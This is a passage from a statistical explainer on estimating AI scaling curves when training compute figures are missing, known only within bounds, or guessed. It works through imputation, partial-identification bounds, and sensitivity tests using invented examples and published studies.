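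In the invented example, suppose that all models have the same release date, true log compute has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, and scores among models with equal compute have a standard deviation of 5 points. If developers disclose compute only for the half of their models that used the least, the slope among the disclosed models is still 10, the true value. The narrower range makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error of 2.8 for ten disclosed models, compared with 1.7 for ten models from the full range. But if developers disclose compute only for the half with the lowest scores, the slope falls to 7.4, because most of the high-compute models left in the data are those that scored badly for their compute.

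The reason for secrecy therefore matters. If companies hide compute figures to protect a lead in computing capacity, as Wan and colleagues suspect, then whether a figure is missing depends on compute, and the gaps don't bias the slope. If a company instead hides its compute because a low figure would reveal how good its methods are, the condition fails. Bartlett and colleagues note that analysts usually can't tell from the observed data which is the case, so they have to rely on what they know about the subject.

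McCandlish's belief that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors is a reason to doubt that models with no compute figure can safely be dropped. Suppose half of all developers have methods worth 5 extra points at any given compute. If they never disclose compute, the slope fitted to the other developers' models is still 10 points per order of magnitude, but forecasts for the efficient developers are 5 points too low. If they instead disclose compute for their small models, which average 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for their large ones, which average 10²⁶, their advantage raises scores only at the low end of the fit. With equal numbers of disclosed small and large models and a spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude in each group, the fitted slope falls to 9.0.

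Growing secrecy also affects the date coefficient. If the efficient developers' share of the disclosed models falls steadily from half to nothing over three years, the estimated coefficient is 4.2 points a year instead of 5, and the implied yearly efficiency gain is 2.6-fold instead of 3.2-fold.

Developer fixed effects, which give each developer's line its own height, solve this problem only for developers that disclose some of their figures. If a developer discloses nothing and its models score 5 points above the common line, the reason could be better methods or 3.2 times as much compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports efficiency differences of up to 61-fold between developers, but its estimates for closed developers such as OpenAI rest on outside guesses of their compute. One disclosed figure would help, but with 5 points of scatter, the height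 of that developer's line would still have a standard error of about 5 points.

### Extrapolating from what remains

Even an unbiased slope has to be extrapolated to the models being forecast. Suppose the ten disclosed models average 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10²⁶, the fitted line has a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% interval of 8.5 points either way, or about nine months of frontier progress at 11.5 points a year. The interval is also valid only if the line stays straight. If the slope halved above 10²⁵ FLOP and all the disclosed models were below that, the forecast for 10²⁶ would be 5 points too high, and the error could not be detected from the data.

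The recent models that do have compute figures also used very similar amounts of training compute. Epoch AI's table lists seven open-weight models from July 2025 to January 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They score between 141 and 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If models with equal compute differed by 5 points, a slope fitted to these seven would have a standard error of about 40 points per tenfold increase in compute.

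Adding older models widens the range of compute, but the larger ones can be less capable than newer models trained with less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 129, while Kimi K2.5 scores 148 with less than a sixth of the compute. The slope then depends heavily on how well the regression separates the effect of compute from that of release date.

The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* restricted its data mainly to models whose compute estimates Epoch AI rates "Confident" or "Likely". For each of several capability levels, it selected the models that reached that level with less compute than any previous model had, and fitted a line to their log compute over time. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across the levels, and by a weighted average of nearly 60-fold.

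The compute needed to reach one capability level fell about 30,000-fold a year, on a trend line that starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. The author says OpenAI's o1 reached that level earlier, plausibly with less compute, but had no good compute estimate for it. Including o1 might have kept Grok 3 off the line and made the decline less steep. A commenter expected the missing closed models to make the decline look too shallow instead. That can happen when an efficient model is missing from the end of the line, whereas one missing from the start makes the decline look too steep.

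The complete-case result doesn't apply to this method, because the method relies on record-holders instead of averages, and one missing model can change a record. The overall figures were less sensitive to missing models than the result at that one level. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

### Filling in one value per model

Single imputation replaces each missing value with one guess. An obvious guess comes from inverting the scaling curve fitted to the disclosed models, as Epoch AI does with its benchmark curves:

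imputed log compute = (capability − a) / b

Every model filled in this way lies exactly on the fitted line. Adding it to the regression leaves the slope unchanged but shrinks the reported standard error, which is

residual standard deviation / √(sum of squared distances from average log compute)

For ten disclosed models with a residual standard deviation of 5 and a compute standard deviation of 1, the slope's standard error is 5 / √9, or about 1.7. Adding ten imputed models that cover the same range, all with zero residuals, lowers the residual standard deviation to 3.3 and doubles the sum of squared compute deviations under the root to 18. The standard error drops to about 0.8. If the fitted slope is 10, its 95% interval narrows from 6.2–13.8 to 8.3–11.7. With ninety imputed models, the standard error would be 0.15. The imputed models add no information about how capability depends on compute,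 because their values come from the line fitted to the first ten models.

Epoch AI's rule against using benchmark-based compute estimates in such regressions prevents this. Its database records the estimation method, so users can filter these estimates out. An analyst who has already used them can get a valid standard error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the list of models and redoing both the imputation and the regression each time. The slopes will have a standard deviation of roughly 1.7, as they would without the imputed models.

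The capability scores can cause the same circularity if they are calculated using compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by estimating capability from benchmark results alone, without compute or release dates. Relating their scores to compute estimates from hardware or token counts is therefore not circular.

An inverted curve also estimates effective compute, so it overstates the real compute of developers with better methods. The overstatement grows the longer an analyst uses the same curve. In the invented example, frontier scores rise by 11.5 points a year. A curve with a slope of 10 points per order of magnitude and no date term therefore implies that compute grows by 1.15 orders of magnitude, or 14-fold, a year. Compute actually grows 4.5-fold, and better methods account for the rest of the implied growth.

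### Using the score when imputing

Epoch AI's rule seems to contradict standard statistical advice. Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, say that an imputation model should contain every variable in the main analysis, including the outcome, which here is capability. D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler (2023), in *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model*, resolve the conflict by showing that this advice is right for random imputation but wrong for fixed guesses.

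To apply their argument to the invented example, suppose that a random half of a large set of models have no compute figure. The fitted slope is a covariance divided by a variance, so an imputation method has to get that ratio right.

| Value filled in for each undisclosed model | Spread of filled-in values | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the disclosed models | 0 | 10 |
| Random draw around that average | 1 | 5 |
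| Best prediction from the model's score | 0.89 | 11.1 |
| Random draw around that prediction | 1 | 10 |
| Inverted scaling curve | 1.12 | 10, copied from the disclosed models |

Filling in the average compute halves both the covariance between compute and score and the variance of compute, so their ratio, the slope, stays right. Random draws around the average restore the variance, but they are unrelated to capability, so the covariance remains too small. Predicting compute from the score restores the covariance, but the predictions vary less than true compute does, which makes the slope too steep. Random draws around these predictions restore both the covariance and the variance.

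D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues find the same pattern in an example with a true slope of 2. Filling in fixed guesses gives a slope of 2 when the imputation omits the outcome and about 2.1 when it uses it, while random draws give 1.4 and 2 respectively. They also describe a real case, the heart-disease risk model QRISK, whose developers first imputed missing cholesterol values at random without using the outcome and got a coefficient of 0.00 for the cholesterol ratio. After they included the outcome, the coefficient was 3.22 for women and 3.30 for men.

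### Multiple imputation

A single set of random draws still makes the slope look too precise, because the draws enter the regression as if they were real data. Multiple imputation corrects this. The analyst first uses the disclosed models to fit a formula that predicts log compute from capability and release date. With only ten such models, the formula is uncertain, so the analyst draws a plausible version of it at random, then uses that version to draw a compute value for each undisclosed model. Repeating both draws perhaps 40 times produces 40 complete datasets, and the analyst fits the scaling curve to each.

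The final slope is the average of the 40. Its variance comes from Rubin's rules, named after Donald Rubin:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

Here W is the average squared standard error within a dataset, B is the variance of the slopes between datasets, and m is the number of datasets. With ten disclosed and ten undisclosed models of the same date, large-sample formulas give a standard error of 1.18 within each dataset and a standard deviation of 0.97 for the slopes between datasets. If m is large, the total standard error is √(1.18² + 0.97²), or about 1.5. Inverting the curve gave 0.8, and dropping the undisclosed models gave 1.7.

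Multiple imputation adds very little precision to the compute coefficient. Hughes and colleagues explain that when only the main explanatory variable has missing values, the incomplete cases contain very little information about its coefficient. In a simulation with half of one variable missing, Bartlett and colleagues found that estimates of that variable's slope varied by 0.044 whether they dropped the incomplete cases or imputed the missing values. Imputation did reduce the variation for a second variable, which had no missing values, from 0.044 to 0.034. Imputing compute could likewise make the date coefficient more precise, if the imputation model is right.

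### The assumption about closed models

Ordinary multiple imputation assumes that models with disclosed and undisclosed compute used the same compute on average if they have the same capability and date. Dropping the undisclosed models instead assumes that the two groups have the same capability on average at the same compute and date. If undisclosed models are exactly as efficient as disclosed ones, the assumption behind dropping them holds, but the one behind imputation can still fail.

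Suppose disclosed models average 10²⁴ FLOP and an equal number of undisclosed models average 10²⁶, with a spread of 1 order of magnitude in each group and equal efficiency. Dropping the undisclosed models gives the correct slope of 10. Multiple imputation underestimates their average, at 10^25.6, because very high scores among the disclosed models are partly luck, and this raises the slope to 11.0. White and Carlin (2010), in *Bias and efficiency of multiple imputation compared with complete-case analysis*, found bias in the same direction in simulations where missingness didn't depend on the outcome, given the explanatory variables. They warn against choosing between the methods by comparing standard errors, which would favour imputation here. The textbook section *When not to use multiple imputation* notes that the differences in their simulations were often small, and that imputation did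 better as more predictive variables became available.

If closed developers are more efficient, multiple imputation also treats part of their efficiency advantage as extra compute. Suppose closed and open models use the same compute on average, but closed ones score 5 points higher. Imputation then overstates the closed models' compute by 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold. Adding random noise doesn't correct this, because the noise is centred on the wrong value.

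Sperrin and Martin (2020), in *Multiple imputation with missing indicators as proxies for unmeasured variables*, study a similar problem in health records, where a missing cholesterol test may reflect something about the patient that nobody recorded. Their remedy is to add a variable to the final regression that marks which values were missing. When missingness coincides exactly with the unrecorded trait and the trait is unrelated to the missing variable, this recovers the correct slope but understates the effect of the trait. By their formula, the estimated advantage of closed developers in the invented example would be

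5 × 25 / (100 + 25) = 1 point

Here 25 is the variance of capability among models with equal compute, and 100 is the variance due to compute. The imputation has already attributed the other 4 points to compute. A forecaster who used the result to judge closed developers' efficiency would conclude that they had almost no advantage.

Better imputation requires evidence about compute that doesn't come from capability. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that used national exam results at age 16 to help impute missing IQ scores at age 15. For a closed model, the equivalent could be an estimate of compute based on chips and training time. If that estimate has an independent error of 0.61 orders of magnitude, as in Epoch AI's "Likely" class, combining it with the score reduces the 2.5-fold overstatement to 1.8-fold. A "Confident" estimate reduces it to 1.3-fold.

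## When compute is known only within bounds

For some models, outsiders have no credible estimate of training compute but know an upper bound, a lower bound, or both. Compute is then an interval-valued regressor, an explanatory variable known only to lie within an interval. Fitting a trend to the interval instead of a single guess gives a range of slopes and a range of forecasts. Each range is an identified set, meaning all the values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions.

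### Where the bounds come from

Some bounds come from developers, such as McCandlish's upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Hardware also sets an upper limit on training compute, because a run can't use more operations than its chips can perform. If utilization is at most 50%, 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can perform at most 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Smaller clusters have proportionally lower limits. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The limit for a run at Horinger would therefore be about one-fourteenth of the limit for an equally long run at Colossus 2.

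A limit based on one cluster is wrong if the developer also used chips elsewhere, so a limit based on all of a company's chips is safer, though much looser. Epoch AI's best guess in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. On the assumptions above, 4 million H100s could perform 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 170 times McCandlish's figure.

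Legal thresholds can provide a lower limit on a model's training compute. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Neither law requires developers to publish the compute figure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Outsiders therefore know whether a model crossed a threshold only if the developer or a regulator tells them. Systemic-risk status and published safety documents don't settle the question, because the EU can give that status to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP for other reasons, and a company can publish safety documents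 that no law requires.

The thresholds may also change. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed applying rules for large developers from 10²⁵ FLOP, and that it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. If a developer confirmed that such a rule covered a model known to have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, outsiders would know that its training compute was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

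A fixed threshold becomes less informative as training runs grow. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, and more than 200 notable models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030. Those models would differ in compute by orders of magnitude.

### The problem with midpoints

Replacing each interval with its midpoint and running an ordinary regression is ad hoc and not valid in general, according to *Inference for a linear regression model with an interval-censored covariate* (Gómez Melis, Espinal and Lagakos, 2003). It does work for a straight line if the true values scatter evenly around the midpoint regardless of the model's release date, because the error is then Berkson error. But an analyst who knows only the two limits can't tell where between them the average true value lies.

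Epoch AI finds that a few models use nearly as much compute as the largest training run and many use much less, so a wide interval near the frontier probably contains more models in its lower half. If a developer kept a run just small enough to avoid a legal threshold, however, the run's compute would be at the very top of its interval.

The midpoint of a compute range depends on the scale. Between 10^25.5 and 10^26.5 FLOP, it is 10^26 on a log scale and 1.7 × 10^26 on a linear one. If either bound is missing, there is no midpoint.

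### Bounds without a formula for the curve

Manski and Tamer (2002), in *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome*, showed what can be learned without any assumption about where the true values lie inside their intervals. Let x be a model's true log compute, x_L and x_U its lower and upper limits, and m(x) the average capability of models with log compute x. Manski and Tamer make three assumptions:

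- Interval: x is always between x_L and x_U.
- Monotonicity: m(x) never falls as x rises.
- Mean independence: among models with the same true compute, the limits carry no further information about average capability.

Now group the models by their limits. The average score of a group is an average of m(x) over its interval, so it must be between m(x_L) and m(x_U). It follows that, for any x,

highest group average with x_U ≤ x  ≤  m(x)  ≤  lowest group average with x_L ≥ x

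Models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP must on average be at least as capable as any group of models known to have used no more than that, and no more capable than any group known to have used at least that much. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of such methods, proves that the bounds are sharp, meaning these assumptions alone can't narrow them.

Suppose three large groups of models have the same release date. The first group used exactly 10^24 FLOP and averages 120 points, the second used exactly 10^25 and averages 130, and the third used between 10^25.5 and 10^26.5 and averages 145.

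| Log compute | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 130 | 130 |
| 25.2 | 130 | 145 |
| 26 | 130 | no limit |
| 27.5 | 145 | no limit |

There is no upper bound at 10²⁶ FLOP because no group is certain to have used that much or more. Beyond the data, monotonicity implies only that larger models won't be worse on average, so a forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the curve.

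Interpolation is easier, especially if the analyst knows how compute is distributed. Asher, Novosad and Rafkin (2018), in *Partial Identification of Expectations with Interval Data*, study data in which every value falls into one of several adjoining bins. The Manski–Tamer bounds for any point in a bin are then the averages of the bins on either side. If models with log compute of 24–25, 25–26 and 26–27 average 125, 135 and 145 points, the average at 25.25 is between 125 and 145. If the analyst also knows that models are spread evenly across the middle bin, the average at 25.25 can be no higher than about 138.3. Averages at higher compute levels must be at least as high, so a larger value would raise the bin's average above 135 even if the models below 25.25 averaged only 125.

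Asher and colleagues also show that averages over a range can have much tighter bounds than the value at a single point. With models spread evenly, the average over log compute from 25 to 26.1 must be between 135 and 135.9, because the data already give the average for most of that range.

They apply this to deaths among American women aged 50–54. Among those with a high school education or less, annual deaths rose by 128 per 100,000 between 1992 and 2015. But this group shrank from 64% of women to 39% and became more disadvantaged. Among the least educated 64% in both years, the rise was much smaller, with bounds of 29 to 38 per 100,000. Comparing models above a legal threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP across years has a similar problem, because the mix of models above it changes.

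Mean independence is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend for AI models. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* warns that it can fail when the reason a detail is missing is related to the outcome. Anthropic might be more willing than its competitors to announce an upper limit on training compute because it believes it trains more efficiently. Its models would score higher than others with the same compute, so knowing that a model came with such a limit would help predict its score. The survey describes work by Aucejo, Bugni and Hotz (2017) that drops the assumption for data with missing values. They found that the exact identified set was usually too complex to compute, so they provided larger sets that contain it.

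### Bounds on a slope

A forecaster usually wants a straight line that extends beyond the data. Consider three individual models with the same release date:

| Model | Log compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 120 |
| B | 25 | 130 |
| C | between 25.5 and 26.5 | 145 |

If s is model C's log compute minus 25, the least-squares slope through the three points is

b = ( 17.5 + 20 × s ) / ( 1 + s + s² )

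The slope is 15.7 points per tenfold increase in compute at the lower limit, where s is 0.5, and 10.0 at the upper limit, where s is 1.5. It falls steadily between the limits, so the identified set is 10.0 to 15.7. Setting C to its log-scale midpoint would give a slope of 12.5, and the ordinary midpoint would give 11.2.

The uncertainty grows with extrapolation. At a log compute of 27.5, the fitted line predicts 155 points if C is at its upper limit and 174 if at its lower limit. That 19-point difference equals more than a year and a half of frontier progress at the invented example's rate of 11.5 points a year.

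This range contains every slope that the analyst could have obtained had C's developer published its compute. It doesn't require the true relation to be a straight line. Manski and Tamer's approach can give a narrower answer if the analyst does assume one. The line must then satisfy

a + b × x_L  ≤  average score of the group  ≤  a + b × x_U

for every group of models with the same limits. If the regression includes release date, d × date is added to both ends.

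If A, B and C were the averages of large groups instead of single models, A and B would determine the line exactly, with a slope of 10. That line runs from 135 to 145 across C's interval, so C's average of 145 just fits. An average of 148 would mean that at least one of the assumptions was wrong. Without group B, the slope could be anything from 10 to 16.7.

If A and B are single models, they can't be used to determine the slope this way, because their scores include scatter. Analysts will usually have to work with single models, since few AI models share the same compute bounds and release date.

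### Searching inside the intervals

In the example with A, B and C, the extreme slopes are at the ends of C's interval, but an extreme can also be inside the interval. If C's log compute is between 24.5 and 26.5, the slope is 10 at both ends but reaches 17.6 at 25.07. An analyst who checked only the ends would wrongly conclude that C's compute made no difference to the slope.

The slope rises and then falls because moving C changes both the numerator and the denominator of the slope. When C is close to B, its high score makes the line steep. As C moves right, the same rise in score is spread over more compute, so the line flattens. The line also flattens if C moves far enough left, because C then pairs a high score with low compute.

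When several models have uncertain compute, the value for one model that gives the highest or lowest slope depends on the values for the others. Suppose B's log compute is also uncertain, between 24.5 and 25.5, while C's is again between 25.5 and 26.5. The four combinations of end points give slopes from 9.3 to 16.4, but the maximum is 16.7, with B at 24.68. Twenty uncertain models would have about a million combinations of end points, and even checking them all could miss the extremes.

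A computer can search for the highest slope. It starts with a random compute value for each model within its interval, then changes one model's value at a time to whichever makes the slope steepest, until no such change helps. It repeats this from many starting points because a single search can stop at a slope that isn't the highest possible. The lowest slope, highest forecast and lowest forecast each need a separate search, since the steepest line doesn't always give the highest forecast.

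*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes testing one candidate line at a time as an alternative for large samples. Checking whether a line belongs to the identified set is a convex optimization problem, which computers solve reliably. Tracing the set's boundary is harder because the set can have an irregular shape.

### Limits on one side only

Model C has the highest score, so moving it far to the right flattens the line. This can happen when only a lower limit on its compute is known, but an upper limit prevents it.

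| What is known about C's log compute | Slope | Forecast at 27.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 25.5 and 26.5 | 10.0 to 15.7 | 155 to 174 |
| At least 25.5 | above 0, up to 15.7 | 125 to 174 |
| At least 25.5, at most 28.2 | 5.6 to 15.7 | 141 to 174 |
| At most 26.5, at least 24.5 | 10.0 to 17.6 | 155 to 181 |

With only a lower limit of 25.5 on C's compute, the slope falls towards zero as the assumed compute increases. The table's upper limit of 28.2 is very loose, since it counts all the chips of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but it still keeps the slope above 5.6.

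An upper limit of 26.5 keeps the slope at 10 or more if C used at least 10^24.5 FLOP. Without that condition, the slope could be negative, because C might have achieved the best score with the least compute. The condition is mild, since 10^24.5 is less than a third of B's compute, but the analyst should state it.

Analysts sometimes record every model above a compute threshold as if it were exactly at the threshold. Rigobon and Stoker (2009), in *Bias from Censored Regressors*, show that this makes the estimated effect too large, which they call expansion bias. Differences in compute above the threshold disappear from the data, but the differences in score remain. With normally distributed log compute and a true slope of 10, the fitted slope is 11.2 when the top sixth of models are recorded at the threshold and 14.7 when the top half are. Treating the compute of those models as an interval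 with no upper limit avoids the bias without discarding the models.

### A model that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose C's developer says the model used more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but less than 10²⁶, so its log compute is between 25 and 26. The slope is then between 12.5 and 17.6, and the forecast at 27.5 is between 163 and 181. The curve is steeper and the forecast higher than with the original interval because C is now assumed to have reached the same score with less compute.

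That conclusion is wrong if C did well because of better methods. Suppose C used just under 10²⁶ FLOP and 5 of its 145 points came from methods that A and B lacked. The true slope is then 10, which is outside the bounds. This is a failure of mean independence, and varying C's compute within its bounds can't reveal it. If the analyst allows for an advantage of 0 to 5 points, the range widens to 10.0–17.6 and includes the true slope.

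The upper limit is more useful for measuring efficiency. If older models follow a line that reaches 140 points at 10²⁶ FLOP, a model that scores 145 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is at least 5 points above the line. If the line rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to at least a 3.2-fold increase in compute, ignoring scatter in the scores. Only a lower limit on compute would show how much larger the advantage could be.

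McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of the 2026 Claude models, so it is weaker than an upper limit on C for each one. If the data included five such models, at least three would have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. For each of the ten ways to choose three of the five, the analyst could apply the limit to those three, leave the other two with their wider limits, and find the range of slopes. The identified set is the union of the ten ranges. Applying the upper limit to all five models would give a narrower range, but the statement doesn't support that.

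### Getting a single estimate

Likelihood methods produce one slope instead of a range, by adding assumptions about how compute is distributed. For a model with a known compute figure, the likelihood is the probability density of its score given that figure. For a model with an interval, the method averages this density over all the compute values in the interval:

likelihood of one model = ∫ f( score | x ) dW(x), from x_L to x_U

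Here f describes the scatter of scores around the scaling curve and W is the distribution of log compute. The analyst multiplies the likelihoods of all the models and finds the curve that maximizes the product.

Gómez Melis and colleagues assumed that the uncertain variable can take only a limited number of values, and estimated the probability of each. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (Toloba, Langohr and Gómez Melis, 2026) extends the method to continuous variables. Its program divides the variable's scale at every bound in the data. It then alternates between estimating how many cases belong in each segment and re-estimating the regression, until neither changes. The data can't determine how cases are distributed within a segment, so Toloba and colleagues assume they are spread evenly.

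The estimate of C's compute can depend on the distribution assumed within the bounds. Suppose the analyst knows that the curve is a straight line through A and B and that scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. If all values of log compute between 25.5 and 26.5 are equally likely beforehand, C's score of 145 implies an average log compute of 26.14. If models instead become ten times rarer with each order of magnitude of compute, the average is 25.98. The assumed distribution would matter more if the interval were wider or the scores noisier.

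Toloba and colleagues also make assumptions that fit AI data poorly. They assume that the uncertain variable is independent of the other explanatory variables, but compute rises with release date. They call this assumption a simplification and discuss a possible way to relax it. They also assume that an interval carries no information about where the true value lies within it, which would be false if developers kept their runs just below a legal threshold.

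Another condition concerns parts of the scale where exact values are never observed. Toloba and colleagues give the example of a chemical test that can't measure concentrations below its detection limit, so no amount of data can show how concentrations are distributed below it. Compute has the same problem at the top of the scale if no developer publishes an exact figure for a frontier model. The estimated slope would then depend on an assumption about the models that matter most to the forecast.

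Regulators could help by publishing an anonymous list of training compute figures for a comparable set of frontier models. *The two-sample linear regression model with interval-censored covariates* combines one dataset that has outcomes and intervals with another that has exact values but no outcomes. The second dataset makes a single estimate possible, and the paper uses this approach to study income and body mass index. For AI, the anonymous list would serve as the second dataset. Outsiders could use it to learn how compute is distributed within the intervals, though they would still need to assume that the intervals' limits are unrelated to efficiency.

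### Adding sampling error

Like the reverse-regression bounds for mismeasured compute, an identified set is the range of values that would remain possible even with unlimited data of the same kind. But its ends are estimates, because a different sample of models would give different scores.

Suppose a larger dataset also gives a slope between 10.0 and 15.7, with a standard error of 1.5 at each end. The analyst could estimate these standard errors by resampling the models and repeating the search. Extending each end outward by the usual 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 7.1 to 18.6. In large samples, this interval covers the whole identified set with at least 95% probability.

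*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) points out that a researcher may want the interval to cover only the true slope, not the whole set. If the set is wide, the true slope can be close to at most one of its ends, so only errors at that end are likely to exclude it. A margin of 1.645 standard errors is then enough, which gives an interval of 7.5 to 18.2.

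The smaller margin is too small when the identified set is narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. Imbens and Manski therefore choose a multiplier C that satisfies

Φ( C + width / standard error ) − Φ( −C ) = 0.95

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the width is that of the estimated set, and the standard error is the larger of the two standard errors if they differ. C is 1.96 when the set has zero width, 1.77 when it is half a standard error wide, and close to 1.645 for the set in the example.

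If the analyst collected four times as many models with equally wide compute bounds, the standard errors would halve and the interval for the true slope would narrow from 7.5–18.2 to 8.8–16.9. The identified set would still be 5.7 points wide. Only better information about compute or a stronger assumption could narrow it.

When groups are small, sampling error also tends to make the range between the Manski–Tamer bounds on average capability too narrow. The lower bound is the highest of several group averages, and the highest is often one that sampling error has raised, so the estimated lower bound tends to be too high. Likewise, the estimated upper bound tends to be too low. Merging groups with similar limits reduces the noise, but the merged group needs an interval wide enough to contain all the original ones.

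## Testing how far a conclusion depends on guessed compute

Analysts sometimes keep frontier models in a regression by using a guess of their training compute. A sensitivity analysis shows how wrong the guess would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The analyst refits the curve with other values to find the tipping point, which is the value at which the conclusion fails. If no credible estimate of the model's compute lies beyond the tipping point, the conclusion holds across the credible range for that model. Unlike the bounds in the previous section, this method doesn't require agreement on limits beforehand, because readers can compare the tipping point with their own estimates.

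### Changing one model

The conclusion has to be specific enough to fail, for example "a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer than 9 points". Suppose that nine models have published compute figures, evenly spaced from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. They all lie on a line that passes through 120 points at 10²⁴ FLOP and rises by 10 points per tenfold increase. A tenth model, at the frontier, scores 140 and has a guessed compute of 10²⁷ FLOP. If s is the guessed log compute minus 24, the slope through all ten models is

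b = ( 37.5 + 18 × s ) / ( 3.75 + 0.9 × s² )

The conclusion seems to hold at the guessed compute, where s is 3 and the slope is 7.7, but it stops holding if the true compute is about a quarter of the guess. At that point, 10^26.4 FLOP, s is 2.41 and the slope reaches 9, and outsiders' guesses can easily be off by that much.

One model out of ten has this much influence because of its leverage, which measures how strongly the fitted line follows a single point. For a regression on compute alone,

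leverage = 1/n + ( log compute − average )² / ( sum of all squared distances from the average )

The frontier model's leverage is 0.72, so if its score rose by 1 point, the fitted line at 10²⁷ FLOP would rise by 0.72 points. The average leverage of the ten models is 0.2. If the frontier model really used 10²⁶ FLOP, the guess is ten times too high and lowers the slope from 10 to 7.7. The same tenfold overestimate for the model at 10²⁴ FLOP would lower the slope only to 9.1.

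High leverage also hides errors. The frontier model scores 10 points below the line fitted to the other nine models, but only 2.8 points below the line fitted to all ten, because including it pulls the line towards it. An analyst who looks for large residuals could miss the discrepancy. In a regression that includes release date and developer, a model's leverage depends on how far its log compute is from the value predicted from its date and developer.

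Changing the frontier model's compute value also changes the fitted slope, so the trend needs to be refitted. With the model at 10²⁶ FLOP, the refitted slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and compute accounts for a 20-point difference between that model and one at 10²⁴. Using the new value with the old slope of 7.7 would give only 15.4 points.

### Changing several models together

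Compute guesses for one developer's models often share an error, so the next test multiplies them all by the same factor. If the regression fits a separate intercept for each developer, this changes only that developer's estimated efficiency and leaves the slope the same.

A harder test lets the error depend on capability. Suppose estimators add λ orders of magnitude to a model's compute for every point by which it scores above the true curve. If w is recorded log compute and y is capability, the slope without this adjustment is

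b = ( cov(w, y) − λ × var(y) ) / ( var(w) − λ × cov(w, y) )

In the earlier example, where estimators of frontier models' compute attributed half of each deviation to compute, var(w) is 0.3125, var(y) is 50 and cov(w, y) is 3.75. The analyst doesn't know λ but can try several values.

| Assumed overestimate for a model 5 points above the curve | Slope |
|---|---|
| none | 12.0 |
| 1.3-fold | 11.4 |
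| 1.8-fold (true) | 10.0 |
| 2.0-fold | 8.6 |
| 2.2-fold | 5.0 |

The slope falls slowly at first and then very quickly. The conclusion that a tenfold increase in compute adds at least 9 points stops holding at a 1.9-fold overestimate, which is barely more than the true overestimate.

### A study of what drives frontier progress

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT included guessed figures in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in February 2026. They asked whether the leading developers owe their position to better methods or to more compute. With data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, they fitted

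logit(score) = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The score is the result on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for random guessing. The period effect is progress that all developers share, the developer effect is what one company does better across its models, and the model effect is what remains. Shared progress added 0.692 between the first and last periods. Dividing that by the slope gives the equivalent increase in compute, which is 0.88 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 7.5.

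Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, a figure that MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) repeated to a wider audience. Methods matter more for smaller models. The compute needed to reach modest scores fell by a factor of up to 8,000, and two models from the same company can differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. The researchers point out that the frontier result implies progress may slow considerably if compute stops growing at its past rate.

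Sixteen of the 809 models have compute figures based on guesses from the website LifeArchitect.AI. One of them is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, entered at 10^27.6 FLOP. The main frontier comparison runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B, at 10^23.9 FLOP, to GPT-4.5. Between these two models, the corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 log-odds on the logit scale. Mertens and colleagues divide this gain into the four components in the second column below. The next two columns show how the components change if the true compute was a tenth of the recorded figure, first for GPT-4.5 alone and then for all of OpenAI's models.

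| Component of the gain, in log-odds | As published | GPT-4.5 alone ten times smaller | All OpenAI models ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Shared progress | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Developer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Model | −1.3 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

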